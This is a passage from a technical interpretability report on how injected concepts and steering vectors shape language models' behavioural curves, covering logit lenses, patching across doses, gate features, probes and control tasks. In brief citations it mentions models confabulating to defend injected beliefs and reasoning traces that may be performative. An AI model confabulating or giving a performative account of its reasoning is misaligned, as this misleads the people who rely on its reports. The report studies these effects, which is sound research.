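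The ambiguous questions are more informative. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked six questions like whether pineapple belongs on pizza, to which the model answered "yes" about half the time on average. A shift of 4.4 would raise 50% to 99%, but the largest change was 8 percentage points, compared with 39 on the detection question. This is good evidence against a uniform shift, although an average of 50% could hide individual questions that sit near 0% or 100%. Answers to four questions on common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, changed by up to 26 points, and under several versions of the prompt they changed more than answers to the detection question did. Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors made "yes" more likely on the detection question by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for real concepts.

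Lederman and Mahowald also applied the lens to their control questions. On 20 plain questions that the models should answer "no", the injection mostly left the ratio of "yes" to "no" at or below its normal level throughout the layers, whereas a general push towards "yes" would have raised it.

They had less success with questions that resembled the original prompt. When they injected a thought into Qwen and asked whether a different model had received one, Qwen answered "yes" about as often as it did about itself, for many choices of injection layer. It had no evidence about the other model, so at those layers the bias towards "yes" seems to come from the format of the question. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen rarely made the claim about the other model, but it still said it felt that it had hands in 29% of coherent answers and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's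 mind in 16%. Both rates were lower than the rate for the original question about Qwen itself at the same setting.

Lederman and Mahowald first took the difference between the two versions as evidence that the model has direct access to its own state. They lost confidence in this after noticing that the prompt about the other model was much longer. An equally long prompt about Qwen itself also produced few detections at the early layers. A short prompt about another model produced far more detections than the long one, though often still significantly fewer than the original question. Prompt length therefore explains much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it.

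In *Detecting the Disturbance*, the same small model did two tasks that can't be solved by a general preference for "yes". It identified which of ten sentences had received the injection with up to 88% accuracy, where chance is 10%, and which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with 83% accuracy for strengths 3 and 7. The researchers also applied the logit lens to a five-sentence version of the first task, with the injection at layer 2. The lens's accuracy was 28% after layer 4, 60% by layer 12 and 72% by layer 20, where it levelled off. Because accuracy did not collapse in the late layers, late-layer attenuation may be specific to the claim of having detected something, but the models and prompts differ too much for the comparison to be strong evidence.

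This objection mainly affects what the behavioural curve measures. A table of layers and strengths would locate the curve's bend just as well if the curve reflected a general shift towards "yes" rather than detection. To explain the shape of detection in particular, the experimenter should make a second table for a control question and subtract it from the first. The control question should start near the same Δ as the detection question, because the same perturbation may have a different effect when the model already strongly favours one answer.

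### When the lens misreads a layer

The lens can misread a middle layer because each layer can store a concept along any direction that suits the layers after it, and only the last few have to match the output matrix. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) recounts how Belrose and colleagues examined the problem in 2023. They found the lens unreliable in early layers, biased towards certain tokens and useless on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. Their alternative, the tuned lens, first passes the activation through a correction that they trained separately for each layer:

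z(ℓ) = W · norm(A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

The matrix A(ℓ) and the offset b(ℓ) are trained to reproduce the model's final output as closely as possible. As a result, when a prompt requires intermediate steps, the tuned lens tends to skip them and show the final answer. This makes it hard to use the tuned lens to check for late-layer attenuation. If "yes" at layer 60 disappeared under the tuned lens, the logit lens might have been inaccurate at that layer, or the tuned lens might have learned to predict what the last layers usually do.

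A comparison of two words is especially open to bias. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) applied the lens to parts of images and compared "dog" with "cat". On pictures of cats, "dog" scored higher until about layer 45, because the lens favoured that word whatever the image contained. A comparison of "yes" and "no" could have the same bias. Subtracting the results of runs without an injection removes any such fixed preference, so the gap between the two conditions is more trustworthy than the level of either. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) also notes that in middle layers the lens's top token is often an ordinary word that isn't one of the possible answers, so a ratio of "yes" to "no" may compare two tiny probabilities.

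Other recent tests are more favourable to the logit lens. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses it to check whether a model has already settled on the right answer at each step of its reasoning. The results matched those of a tuned lens in at least 99.2% of cases. At middle layers, they matched those of Patchscopes in only 75.6% of steps. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a separate prompt and lets the model put it into words. In all the disagreements at those layers, Patchscopes found the right answer and the logit lens missed it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on yes-or-no questions and found little difference, though in a single exploratory run. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tests the logit lens against an outcome, which is more convincing than agreement between lenses. Its logit lens measurements predicted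 at which layers steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.92.

A newer alternative, the Jacobian lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). It multiplies the activation by J(ℓ), the average effect that a small change at layer ℓ has on the last layer's residual stream:

z(ℓ) = W · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ))

If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the ordinary logit lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the two lenses on 29 questions that a 7-billion-parameter model had answered wrongly. The Jacobian lens showed the right answer inside the model in 25 cases and the logit lens in 21, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.125). According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the Jacobian lens works best between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through Claude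 Sonnet 4.5. If that range carried over to a 64-layer model, it would end near layer 59, so we could use the Jacobian lens to check the rise of "yes" after layer 48, but not the fall at the very end.

These tests support the later half of the trajectory better than the earlier half. The lens seems to miss answers more often than it shows false ones, so the lack of a readable answer before layer 48 is weak evidence that the model hasn't formed one. The model may already have represented the answer in a form that the lens can't read. The strong "yes" around layer 60 is more credible, because it appears late, depends on the injection and has a counterpart in several models.

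A column of the table is also safer to interpret than a row. If the lens picks up only part of the signal at layer 50, but the same part at every strength, the values in that column are too small but the shape is still roughly right. Comparing layer 50 with layer 60 is riskier because the lens may pick up a different share of the signal at each layer. But if the lens picks up nothing at a layer, that column stays flat, so an experimenter who finds a flat column should check the layer with a probe before concluding that the injection had no effect there.

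## Testing by intervention whether the measured quantity shapes the curve

A table of layers and strengths shows where a bend first appears in a recorded quantity. It is tempting to go one step further and treat that quantity as the source of the bend in behaviour. Written out, the inference runs:

1. The internal quantity z bends at the same dose as the behaviour.
2. No other recorded quantity bends there.
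3. Therefore the bend in behaviour arises in z.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. Premise 2 is also weaker than it sounds, because an experimenter records only a small fraction of the quantities that could bend. One of the studies below uses a dictionary of about 262,000 internal features for each of 24 layers, or more than six million candidates in total.

### Bends that coincide without causing each other

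Something upstream may change z and the answer separately. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, produced a case like this by fine-tuning models to report numbers from their own activations. One such number was the activation of a single neuron in Llama-3.2-1B at a given token. On ordinary text, the reports correlated closely with the true values. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's activation with a different number. For neurons in late layers, at tokens before the end of the text, the reports followed the new number no better than chance. The model had learned to estimate the activation from other signals that vary with it.

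The measured quantity can also be a copy of the true mediator. If two directions in the activations carry the same signal and later layers use only one of them, a probe on the unused direction will match the mediator's curve at every perturbation strength, even though that direction doesn't affect the answer.

Some quantities react to a perturbation without affecting the output. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an edit that makes two reasoning models write about a topic the user didn't ask for. Under the edit, the models' attention to the true topic rose to two or three times its normal level. When the experimenters set that attention to zero, the models still wrote about the injected topic every time, so the increase did not determine the topic of the answer, even if it was a sign of conflict. In unedited runs, the same removal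 made the models lose the topic.

A quantity measured late in the network may only reflect a decision made in earlier layers. Once the middle layers favour "yes", features associated with affirmative words may switch on at the same perturbation strength at which the decision flips. When Macar and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B the injected-concept task, they picked the 200 features that pushed the answer most strongly towards "Yes" and reset them to the values they take without an injection. The model claimed to detect the injection about as often as before.

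### Patching across doses

All these cases call for the same test, which is to change z alone and see what happens to the curve. The experimenter runs the model at dose d, overwrites z with the value it had at another dose d′ on the same prompt, and lets the remaining layers compute as normal. For a probe with weight vector w, the smallest change to the activation that does this is

h ← h + (z(d′) − z(d)) · w / ‖w‖²

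The change also moves the activation along any direction that isn't perpendicular to w. If w has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction that the later layers use, each unit of movement along w adds 0.3 units along that direction. A small effect may therefore come from this overlap.

Write Y(d, d′) for the score at dose d when z has its value from dose d′. The ordinary behavioural curve is Y(d, d), and its change from dose 0 splits into two parts:

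Y(d, d) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(d, d) − Y(d, 0)] + [Y(d, 0) − Y(0, 0)]

The first bracket is the indirect effect, which passes through z, and the second is the direct effect. Singh, Xu and Gretton (2021), in *Sequential Kernel Embedding for Mediated and Time-Varying Dose Response Curves*, estimated these curves for the US Job Corps, a training programme. The dose was class hours, the outcome was arrests and the suspected mediator was employment. Their estimates suggest that training reduced arrests through routes other than employment.

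Economists have to infer Y(d, d′) from different people, because nobody can receive 1,000 hours of training and also have the job history that would have followed 100 hours. *Double Debiased Machine Learning for Mediation Analysis with Continuous Treatments* (2025) makes strong assumptions to do this, including that no unobserved factor confounds the relationship between treatment and outcome, and that the background variables and the mediator together don't determine the dose. Recordings from a language model would usually violate the second assumption, since the prompt and z together often determine the dose exactly. But the experimenter can produce the missing combination directly by overwriting z, and so doesn't need to infer it.

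Suppose the logit difference is m = −4 + 0.5d + z, and z steps up from 0 to 4 around dose 2:

| Dose d | z | m | m with z held at its dose-0 value | m at dose 0 with z from dose d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | −3.5 | −3.5 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Holding z at its dose-0 value removes the bend and leaves m rising steadily by 0.5 per dose. So z causes the bend, but it accounts for only four of the six units by which m rises in total. Holding z at 4 throughout should make m rise in a straight line from 0 to 2, which would be unlikely if z were merely correlated with m. If z had no influence on m, holding z fixed would leave the curve unchanged, and setting z to 4 at dose 0 would leave m at −4.

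Resetting z at a high dose tests whether the behaviour depends on z, while inserting z at dose 0 tests whether z alone is enough to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that these tests can pick out different parts of a network. In their example, a neuron responds to "Nobel Peace" with the help of an attention head. The behaviour breaks if the neuron, the head or the words' embeddings are disrupted, but only the neuron can restore it alone.

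The softmax makes the two tests look even more different. In the table, z contributes 4 units whether the experimenter resets it at dose 4 or inserts it at dose 0. But the reset lowers the answer's probability from 88% to 12%, while the insertion raises it from 2% to 50%. Comparisons between the two tests should therefore use logit differences where possible.

A successful patch shows that the bend passes through z, but the bend may have arisen earlier. To find where it arose, the experimenter has to patch the inputs to z, then the inputs to those, and so on back to a step whose inputs change smoothly with dose but whose output bends. Patching can also put the network into a state that no dose produces, for example with z from dose 0 and everything else from dose 4. Tang and colleagues found that natural and artificially changed values are carried by partly different sets of attention heads,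 so a patch may engage components that do little in an unpatched run. Patching between neighbouring doses reduces this risk.

### Gates and evidence carriers in Gemma 3

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* comes closest to a full example of this method. Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, mostly at layer 37 of 62 and at strength 4, and ran 100 trials per concept. The model claimed to detect an injection in about 38% of these trials, compared with about 11% at strength 2 and none without an injection. Detection varied widely between concepts. The model detected 55 of them at least 90% of the time and never detected 63.

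One plausible internal quantity was how far a concept's vector extends along the direction from the average undetected concept to the average detected one. It explained 31% of the variance in detection rates. Giving detected concepts the value of a random undetected one lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, but keeping their own value and swapping the rest of the vector lowered it almost as far, to 44.4%. The quantity is therefore a cause of detection but accounts for only part of it.

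To find the rest, the researchers examined the MLPs with transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate an MLP and write its output as a sum of features, each with an activation and a fixed direction. They ranked features by how strongly they pushed the answer towards "No" and called the top 200 "gates". The highest-ranked gate, feature 9959 in layer 45, responds in ordinary text to words just before an emphatic "no". Its activation is highest without an injection and falls as the injection strength moves away from zero in either direction, so its plot against strength is an inverted V.

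Other features, the evidence carriers, become steadily more active as the strength increases in a direction they prefer. Two of them would be enough to produce the gate's profile in a simple model. If one responds to positive strengths and the other to negative ones, and each suppresses the gate by c per unit, then

gate(α) = g − c · max(0, α) − c · max(0, −α) = g − c|α|

where g is the gate's activation without an injection. The real model has hundreds of thousands of carriers, some specific to one subject, such as geological terms for "granite", and some general, such as interjections. Behaviour also suggests that detection doesn't depend on a single direction. For 1,000 pairs of detected concepts, the researchers injected the difference between the two vectors and then its exact opposite. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model detected both.

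To intervene on a feature, Macar and colleagues added (T − F) times its direction to the MLP's output, where F is its current activation and T the target. They call one version "ablation", but since T is the feature's activation without an injection, it is really a patch from dose 0. They tested 100 concepts, with these detection rates:

| Features changed | Reset to dose 0 in injected runs | Inserted into runs without an injection |
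|---|---|---|
| 200 gates | 39.5% → 10.1% | up to 25.1% |
| 441,000 evidence carriers | 38.6% → 13.8% | about 10.5% |
| 200 features that favour "Yes" | almost no change | near zero |

The gates therefore pass on much of the injection's effect, although some of it remains when they are restored to their normal values. The carriers matter as a group, and no small subset of them is necessary.

The researchers then replotted the top gate's activation against steering strength after resetting more and more of its carriers. At strength 4, resetting all of them raised the gate's activation from about 1,700–2,300 to about 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. Resetting features with little influence on the gate left its curve almost unchanged. Two other gates behaved similarly. The experiment patches the carriers across steering strengths and measures the effect on the whole curve. The direction of the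 change is less informative than its size, because the researchers chose carriers that tend to suppress the gate. If the carriers accounted for the entire inverted V, resetting them would also flatten the gate's curve.

The result describes the gate's curve, but the tests of the gates' influence on detection used only one strength. Explaining the behavioural curve would require holding the gates at their normal values at strengths 1, 2, 4 and 8 and checking whether the rise in detection between 2 and 4 disappears. Inserting the gate values from each strength into uninjected runs should reproduce the rise. If the gates fall steadily while detection climbs sharply, the bend in the detection curve arises after the gates, perhaps only in the softmax. The gate's correlation of −0.85 with steering magnitude would fit a steady fall, but a correlation is poor evidence about a curve's shape.

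Macar and colleagues gradually moved the injected vector from the average undetected concept towards the average detected one. The detection rate followed an S-shaped curve and reached 50% at 1.15 times the distance between the two. Recording and patching the gates along this path would show whether the threshold depends on them.

Factors other than the gates also affect how often the model claims a detection. Weakening the model's tendency to refuse requests made detection more common but preserved the inverted V. Adding a trained constant vector at layer 29 raised detection by 75 percentage points. With that vector added, the top gate stayed suppressed and late-layer features took over much of its role. A curve measured under either condition could have the same shape for different reasons.

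### Dividing the effect of strength among features

Patching millions of features one by one would take too long, so Macar and colleagues also estimated each feature's contribution from slopes. With s for steering strength, A for a feature's activation and L for an output such as the logit difference,

contribution of A = (1/ΔL) · ∫ (∂L/∂A) · (∂A/∂s) ds, from zero to the chosen strength

where ΔL is the total change in L. The product is large only if the feature responds to the injection and the output responds to the feature. Across all features of the residual stream at one layer, together with the dictionary's error, the contributions add up to one. Layer 45 had the largest contribution of any MLP layer, and feature 9959 stood out in the analysis for "bread", in agreement with the patching results.

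The product inside the integral is the slope decomposition from earlier in the report, applied to single features. Summing it over all strengths discards the information that would explain a bend, which is which features contribute most where the curve is steep. The calculation already evaluates the product at a series of strengths, using about four forward passes for each, so saving the separate values would require no extra runs.

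However, a feature can affect the output even when its contribution, calculated from slopes, is zero. Suppose A climbs from 0 to 1 by strength 1 and stays there, and the output depends on A only above strength 2. At every strength, at least one of the two slopes is zero, so the contribution of A is zero. Yet resetting A at strength 3 would change the output. Features with a large contribution are good candidates for patching, but a contribution near zero doesn't rule a feature out.

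### Gate heads and router heads

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a task with simpler scoring. The researchers listed ten labelled tokens in a prompt and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to name the position or answer "none", and they took its answer to be whichever of the eleven options had the highest logit at the first output token. Averaged over six sets of labels, Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B named the right position in 54%, 44% and 66% of injected runs, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions.

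The researchers trained a selection procedure to find 32 attention heads in the middle layers whose outputs most affected whether the model named any position. They call these gate heads. They selected one set to suppress reports in injected runs and another to produce reports in clean ones, using prompts with the digits in order, and reused both sets on the other labels. The patches had these effects on the share of runs in which the model named a position, right or wrong:

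| Model | Injected run | Same, gate heads from clean run | Clean run | Same, gate heads from injected run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3% | 18.5% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 39.3% | 37.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.2% | 19.3% | 12.2% | 62.6% |

In Qwen, the suppression is 44 percentage points and the increase only 31. In log-odds, the two shifts are much closer, at 2.0 and 1.8 for Qwen, 1.5 and 1.3 for Llama, and 2.6 and 2.5 for Gemma. These figures are rough because they are calculated from pooled shares, with only 180 clean prompts per model, and the two directions involve partly different heads. Still, much of the apparent asymmetry seems to come from the percentage scale.

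One or two heads in a later layer, the router heads, mainly affect which position the model names. Zou and colleagues showed this by starting from a clean run and replacing the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of runs and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. When the gate heads had clean outputs, giving the router heads outputs from an injected run didn't restore normal reporting. The models still answered "none" in 54% to 76% of runs, compared with 24% to 38% of ordinary injected runs.

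Crossed patches are especially useful because they push two quantities that normally change together in opposite directions, so each implies the opposite result. A common cause would move both sets of heads in an ordinary run, but it can't explain why the answer follows one set when the patch separates them. The separation is imperfect because both sets also have some effect on how often the model names a position.

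These results don't yet explain a behavioural curve, because each model received injections at only one layer and strength. Zou and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 8, measured relative to the original activation's length, and kept the combination of layer and strength with the best accuracy. The chosen strengths were 3 for Qwen, 6 for Llama and 5 for Gemma. They also kept only the 300 concepts with the highest accuracy. The main experiments therefore took place near the top of each model's curve and don't show how accuracy rises with strength.

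One could sweep the injection strength from 0 to 8, record the log-odds of naming a position, and patch the gate heads at each strength with their outputs from every other strength. If the gate heads shape the climb, inserting their outputs from strength 2 into a clean run should produce about as many reports as an ordinary run at strength 2, and likewise for the other strengths. The router heads need a separate sweep, because the model might report an injection at strengths too low for it to name the right position. With the usual 30,000 runs for each of the 81 combinations, one set of labels would take 2.4 million single passes per model, compared with the 1.8 million the researchers ran for some individual conditions.

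The sweep would also help decide which quantity to treat as the dose. Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors produced no more reports than clean runs, so length alone doesn't determine the effect. In Qwen, the main change to the gate heads' keys, which determine where attention goes, was 1.2 times larger for well-reported concepts than for poorly reported ones. The heads' queries were 1.8 times more responsive to that change, and the attention score at the relevant token changed 5.3 times as much. An experimenter could raise the strength for a poorly reported concept until its attention score changed as much as a well-reported concept's. If the model then reported both concepts equally often, the change in attention score would be a better unit of dose than steering strength.

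### Feature dictionaries and judges

Zou and colleagues criticise Macar and colleagues' earlier experiment for using a transcoder, a separately trained approximation whose features may not match the model's own computation, and for relying on another language model to judge free-form answers.

The objection to transcoders affects the measurements more than the interventions. The gate's inverted V and the redrawn gate curves both plot the transcoder's output, and a transcoder trained on ordinary text may misrepresent activations after a strong injection. The changes in detection don't depend on the transcoder's accuracy in the same way, because Macar and colleagues added the features' 200 directions to the real MLP output and let the real model continue. This lowered detection, whatever the features represent. They also replaced the entire output of layer 45's MLP with its average from runs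 without an injection, which requires no transcoder, and detection fell from 39.0% to 24.2%.

Macar and colleagues found that removing whole attention layers had little effect, while Zou and colleagues found that a few dozen heads matter a great deal. This difference may come more from the tasks than from the methods, because when the injection affects only one of ten tokens, attention has to carry the signal to the position where the answer begins. Zou and colleagues did not study the MLPs, so their results don't show that the earlier gate features are an artefact.

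The judge counts incoherent answers as "no detection", which is a serious problem for a curve over strength but a smaller one for the patches at strength 4. Incoherence probably does not explain the drop from 39.5% to 10.1%, because the patch moves features back towards their normal values. Also, when the researchers began the answer with a claim of detection, the model still named the right concept in 46.2% of runs, down from 57.7%. If its answers had been incoherent, it would have failed to name the concept too. Incoherence also cannot explain the rise to 25.1% in uninjected runs, because it only lowers the count.

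First-token scoring avoids the judge but has the same threshold as greedy decoding. For Llama, the correct position had the highest logit of the eleven options in 69% of runs with well-reported concepts, but its average probability was 40%.

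## Information that a probe can read but the model does not use

Macar et al. and Zou et al. found their features and attention heads by measuring how much each one affected the answer. But experimenters usually choose a probe because it predicts a label accurately. A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations of new prompts better than chance. The model uses the property if changing only that property changes the answer. A property can be decodable without being used, because networks compute many things that are irrelevant to the question at hand.

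When a probe reads a quantity that the model does not use, an experimenter can look for a bend in the wrong place. Suppose the activations after layer 20 contain two quantities, u and z. The probe reads u, which rises steadily with the dose. The later layers use z, which stays at 0 up to dose 2 and then jumps to 8. They turn z into a logit difference m = z − 4, so the probability of "yes" jumps from 2% to 98%. The jump is already present in z at layer 20, but an experimenter who records only u and m sees a straight line there and a jump at the output, and wrongly concludes that the layers in between produce the jump. State-trace analysis could expose the mistake, but only if the experiment includes a perturbation that moves u and z differently.

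### What control tasks rule out

Early doubts about probes concerned the probe itself. A flexible probe can learn almost any task from a representation that merely distinguishes the inputs, so its accuracy may reflect its own training more than the network's. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech (noun, verb and so on, 45 tags in all) from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with random tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. The measure is

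selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have got most of that accuracy by memorising.

Selectivity also ranked the layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words. A plot of probe accuracy against depth could therefore peak at a layer for reasons largely unrelated to the property being probed.

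*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. One explanation is that the representation contains the word's identity, which also helps the probe predict random tags.

Experimenters now design controls to test for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a state taken from a chain of reasoning will help a model answer directly. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position in the chain. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels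 within each position. All 50 probes in the main text beat the shuffled-label control. In a perturbation sweep, a probe could take a similar shortcut by recognising the perturbation strength. A control probe trained on one random label per strength would show how easily a probe can do this.

None of these controls involves the model's answer. If a network computed the part of speech of every word and no later layer used it, a probe for parts of speech could still be highly selective.

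### A readable direction with little effect on risk-taking

People tend to take more risk after an open loss, such as a drop in the price of a share they still hold, and less after a settled one. Economists call this the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested language models for it by prompting them for their next wager, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and a level of risk from 1 to 5. The answers depended on whether the outcome was open or settled, but the pattern differed from the human one. For instance, wagers rose after large settled losses.

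The researchers based the internal measurement on a direction in Gemma 3 4B's activations at layer 18, which they found by averaging the difference in activations across 756 matched pairs of prompts about open and settled outcomes. On another 756 pairs, the settled version scored higher along this direction 91.1% of the time. On the 324 pairs of casino and finance prompts that asked for a risky choice, it scored higher 80.6% of the time.

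The score had little relation to the size of the wager once Walsh and Barkett controlled for the subject, the amount and other features of the prompts. Before those controls, prompts that scored one standard deviation higher had wagers 84 francs larger. With them, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant (p = 0.776). Within matched pairs, the difference in score had almost no correlation with the difference in wager (r = 0.072) or in risk level (r = 0.001).

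They then steered the model along the same direction, with positive strengths pushing towards "settled":

| Steering strength | Mean change in wager (francs) | Mean change in risk level |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero in every case. Wagers rose slightly when the researchers pushed in either direction, which is poor evidence of control. The evidence on risk level is less clear, because the level falls with every step from −50 to +150, but the total fall is only 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The researchers don't report confidence intervals, so the fall could easily be chance.

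In an earlier section, we inferred that some later stage must be removing the effect of an internal quantity, because the quantity changed while the behavioural score stayed flat. This experiment suggests that the quantity may instead have no effect on behaviour. Steering raises the score along the direction by construction, but the wagers may stay flat because no later layer uses that direction to choose a number.

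The null result may only mean that the steering was too weak, though. Walsh and Barkett reject this explanation because a negative push should then have reversed the effect. But if a push is too weak to change the answers, so is its opposite, and only noise remains. In their check on the method, the model had to label each situation "realized" or "paper". A strength of +100 raised the share of "realized" only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and accuracy stayed near 50%. (This check used a slightly different direction, and some prompts contained the instruction twice.) If steering hardly affects the answers to a direct question about the property, its failure to affect wagers is weak evidence about how the model chooses them.

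### Number representations that look like an explanation

When the dose is a number in the prompt, as in the painkiller test, the model's representation of numbers could itself bend the behavioural curve. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 100 to 200. If behaviour followed such a representation, equal increases in dose would have less and less effect as the dose rose. An experimenter who saw behaviour flatten at high numbers and found logarithmic spacing inside the model might conclude, without further tests, that the spacing explains the flattening.

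*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) found this logarithmic spacing in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. At all 16 layers in the main analysis, which covered the upper half of each network, the distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 fitted differences in logarithms better than plain differences. The same was true of durations and lengths. For numbers in Llama, the rank correlation of activation distances at the best layers was 0.93 to 0.96 with differences in logarithms and 0.51 to 0.69 with plain differences.

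The spacing did not predict behaviour. When asked which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight", Llama was right 78.5% of the time and Mistral 74.8%. Both were at chance when comparing durations and lengths, possibly because those questions mixed minutes with hours and metres with kilometres. Cacioli had planned a single-unit version for this situation but did not run it.

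To test whether the models used the spacing, Cacioli trained a linear probe to predict the logarithm of the number, shifted activations along the probe's direction and compared the effect with that of ten random directions:

| Model and layer | Mean change in answer probability | Ratio to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 2.8 points | 4.07 |
| Llama, layer 23 (clearest spacing) | 1.1 points | 1.22 |
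| Mistral, layer 13 | 1.1 points | 2.85 |
| Mistral, layer 22 (clearest spacing) | 0.1 points | 2.29 |

In Llama, the layer with the clearest spacing was barely more sensitive to the number direction than to a random one. Cacioli suggests that early layers compare the numbers, while late layers keep them in order for predicting later text. In Mistral, the ratios differ too little to support that account. (For Llama's layer 23, Cacioli's table gives 0.1 points but the text gives 1.1; the figure in the text fits the ratio.)

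The probe is the weak point of this experiment. It had 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit, so it fitted them perfectly at every layer. A control task would have exposed the problem, because a probe like this can fit random labels just as well. Many directions fit equally well, and the probe's training picked one of them. Cacioli checked that the main axis of variation among the numbers also correlated with their logarithms, but did not repeat the intervention with other directions. A shift at layer 23 may also come too late, if attention has already moved the result of the comparison to the token where the model answers.

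### Probe accuracy and the shape of the dose response

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* bears most directly on behavioural curves because it compares probe accuracy with the response to several perturbation strengths. Jia Qing Yap trained linear probes on Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that runs only a fraction of its parameters for each token. The probes were trained to distinguish prompts meant to bring out a trait strongly from prompts meant to suppress it, and Yap turned each probe's weights into a steering vector. In 50 scenarios per condition, the model could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. The table gives the change in tool calls other than questions to the user, in standard deviations, at the setting Yap rated best for each trait.

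| Trait | Layer | Probe R² | Change in independent tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22 | 0.865 | +1.04 |
| Risk calibration | 21 | 0.795 | 0.00 |
| Eagerness to use tools | 21 | 0.792 | +0.39 |
| Deference | 15 | 0.737 | +0.80 |
| Persistence | 23 | 0.561 | +0.28 |

The probes for risk calibration and tool eagerness read the same layer through the same sparse autoencoder and fit almost equally well, but only the eagerness vector made the model do more. The two probes point in nearly perpendicular directions (cosine −0.017). The deference probe fit worse than the risk calibration probe, yet steered the model much better. But the best-fitting probe had the largest effect and the worst-fitting probe had one of the smallest, so results from five traits can't show that probe accuracy is useless as a guide to steering.

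Yap calls the risk direction "causally inert", which seems too strong. Steering with it didn't make the model bolder, but it raised the share of runs with no tool call from 38% without steering to 70%.

The shape of that response is also uncertain, because Yap did not scale the vectors to equal length. The risk vector has a length of 22.5 and the autonomy vector 10.6, so the weakest push towards risk, at α = 1, was about as long as the autonomy push at α = 2. The apparent pure suppression could be the falling part of a curve that rises somewhere below α = 1. This doesn't undermine the comparison with tool eagerness, because that vector is about as long as the risk vector and did raise the number of tool calls at α = 1.

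The odd shape of the tool-eagerness curve depends partly on which score is used. Yap describes a decline at middle strengths followed by a sudden switch. The share of runs without any tool call fits that description, at 38%, 52%, 58% and 26% for strengths 0 to 3. But the average number of independent tool calls rises throughout, from 0.30 to 0.72, 1.48 and 4.00. Fewer agents acted at middle strengths, but those that did made more calls. A steadily rising probe score would therefore match the average number of calls but not the share of runs without one, whether or not the model used the information the probe reads.

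### How steering can miss a quantity that the model uses

In all three studies, steering along a direction that a probe could read failed or nearly failed. The model may still use the information. The experimenters may have steered at the wrong place, along the wrong direction or too weakly to see an effect, or the model may keep the same information elsewhere.

Yap's results show how much a steering vector's effect can depend on which tokens it is added to. At α = 2, the autonomy vector raised independent tool calls by 1.01 standard deviations when Yap added it at every token, but by just 0.02 when Yap added it only while the model was writing. Testing only the second version would have made the strongest vector in the study look useless. Walsh and Barkett added their vector at a single layer and only at the last token, while the earlier tokens still described the original outcome. Gemma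 has a different architecture, so the comparison is loose, but their null result would be more convincing if they had steered at every token.

The layer also matters. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, a nonlinear probe could read five groups of factual concepts at layer 15 of the small model Gemma-2-2B with a score above 0.7. The logit lens found none of them at that layer, and steering there had no effect.

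As for direction, the one that best reveals a property is often a poor one to push along. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions,

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · Δμ

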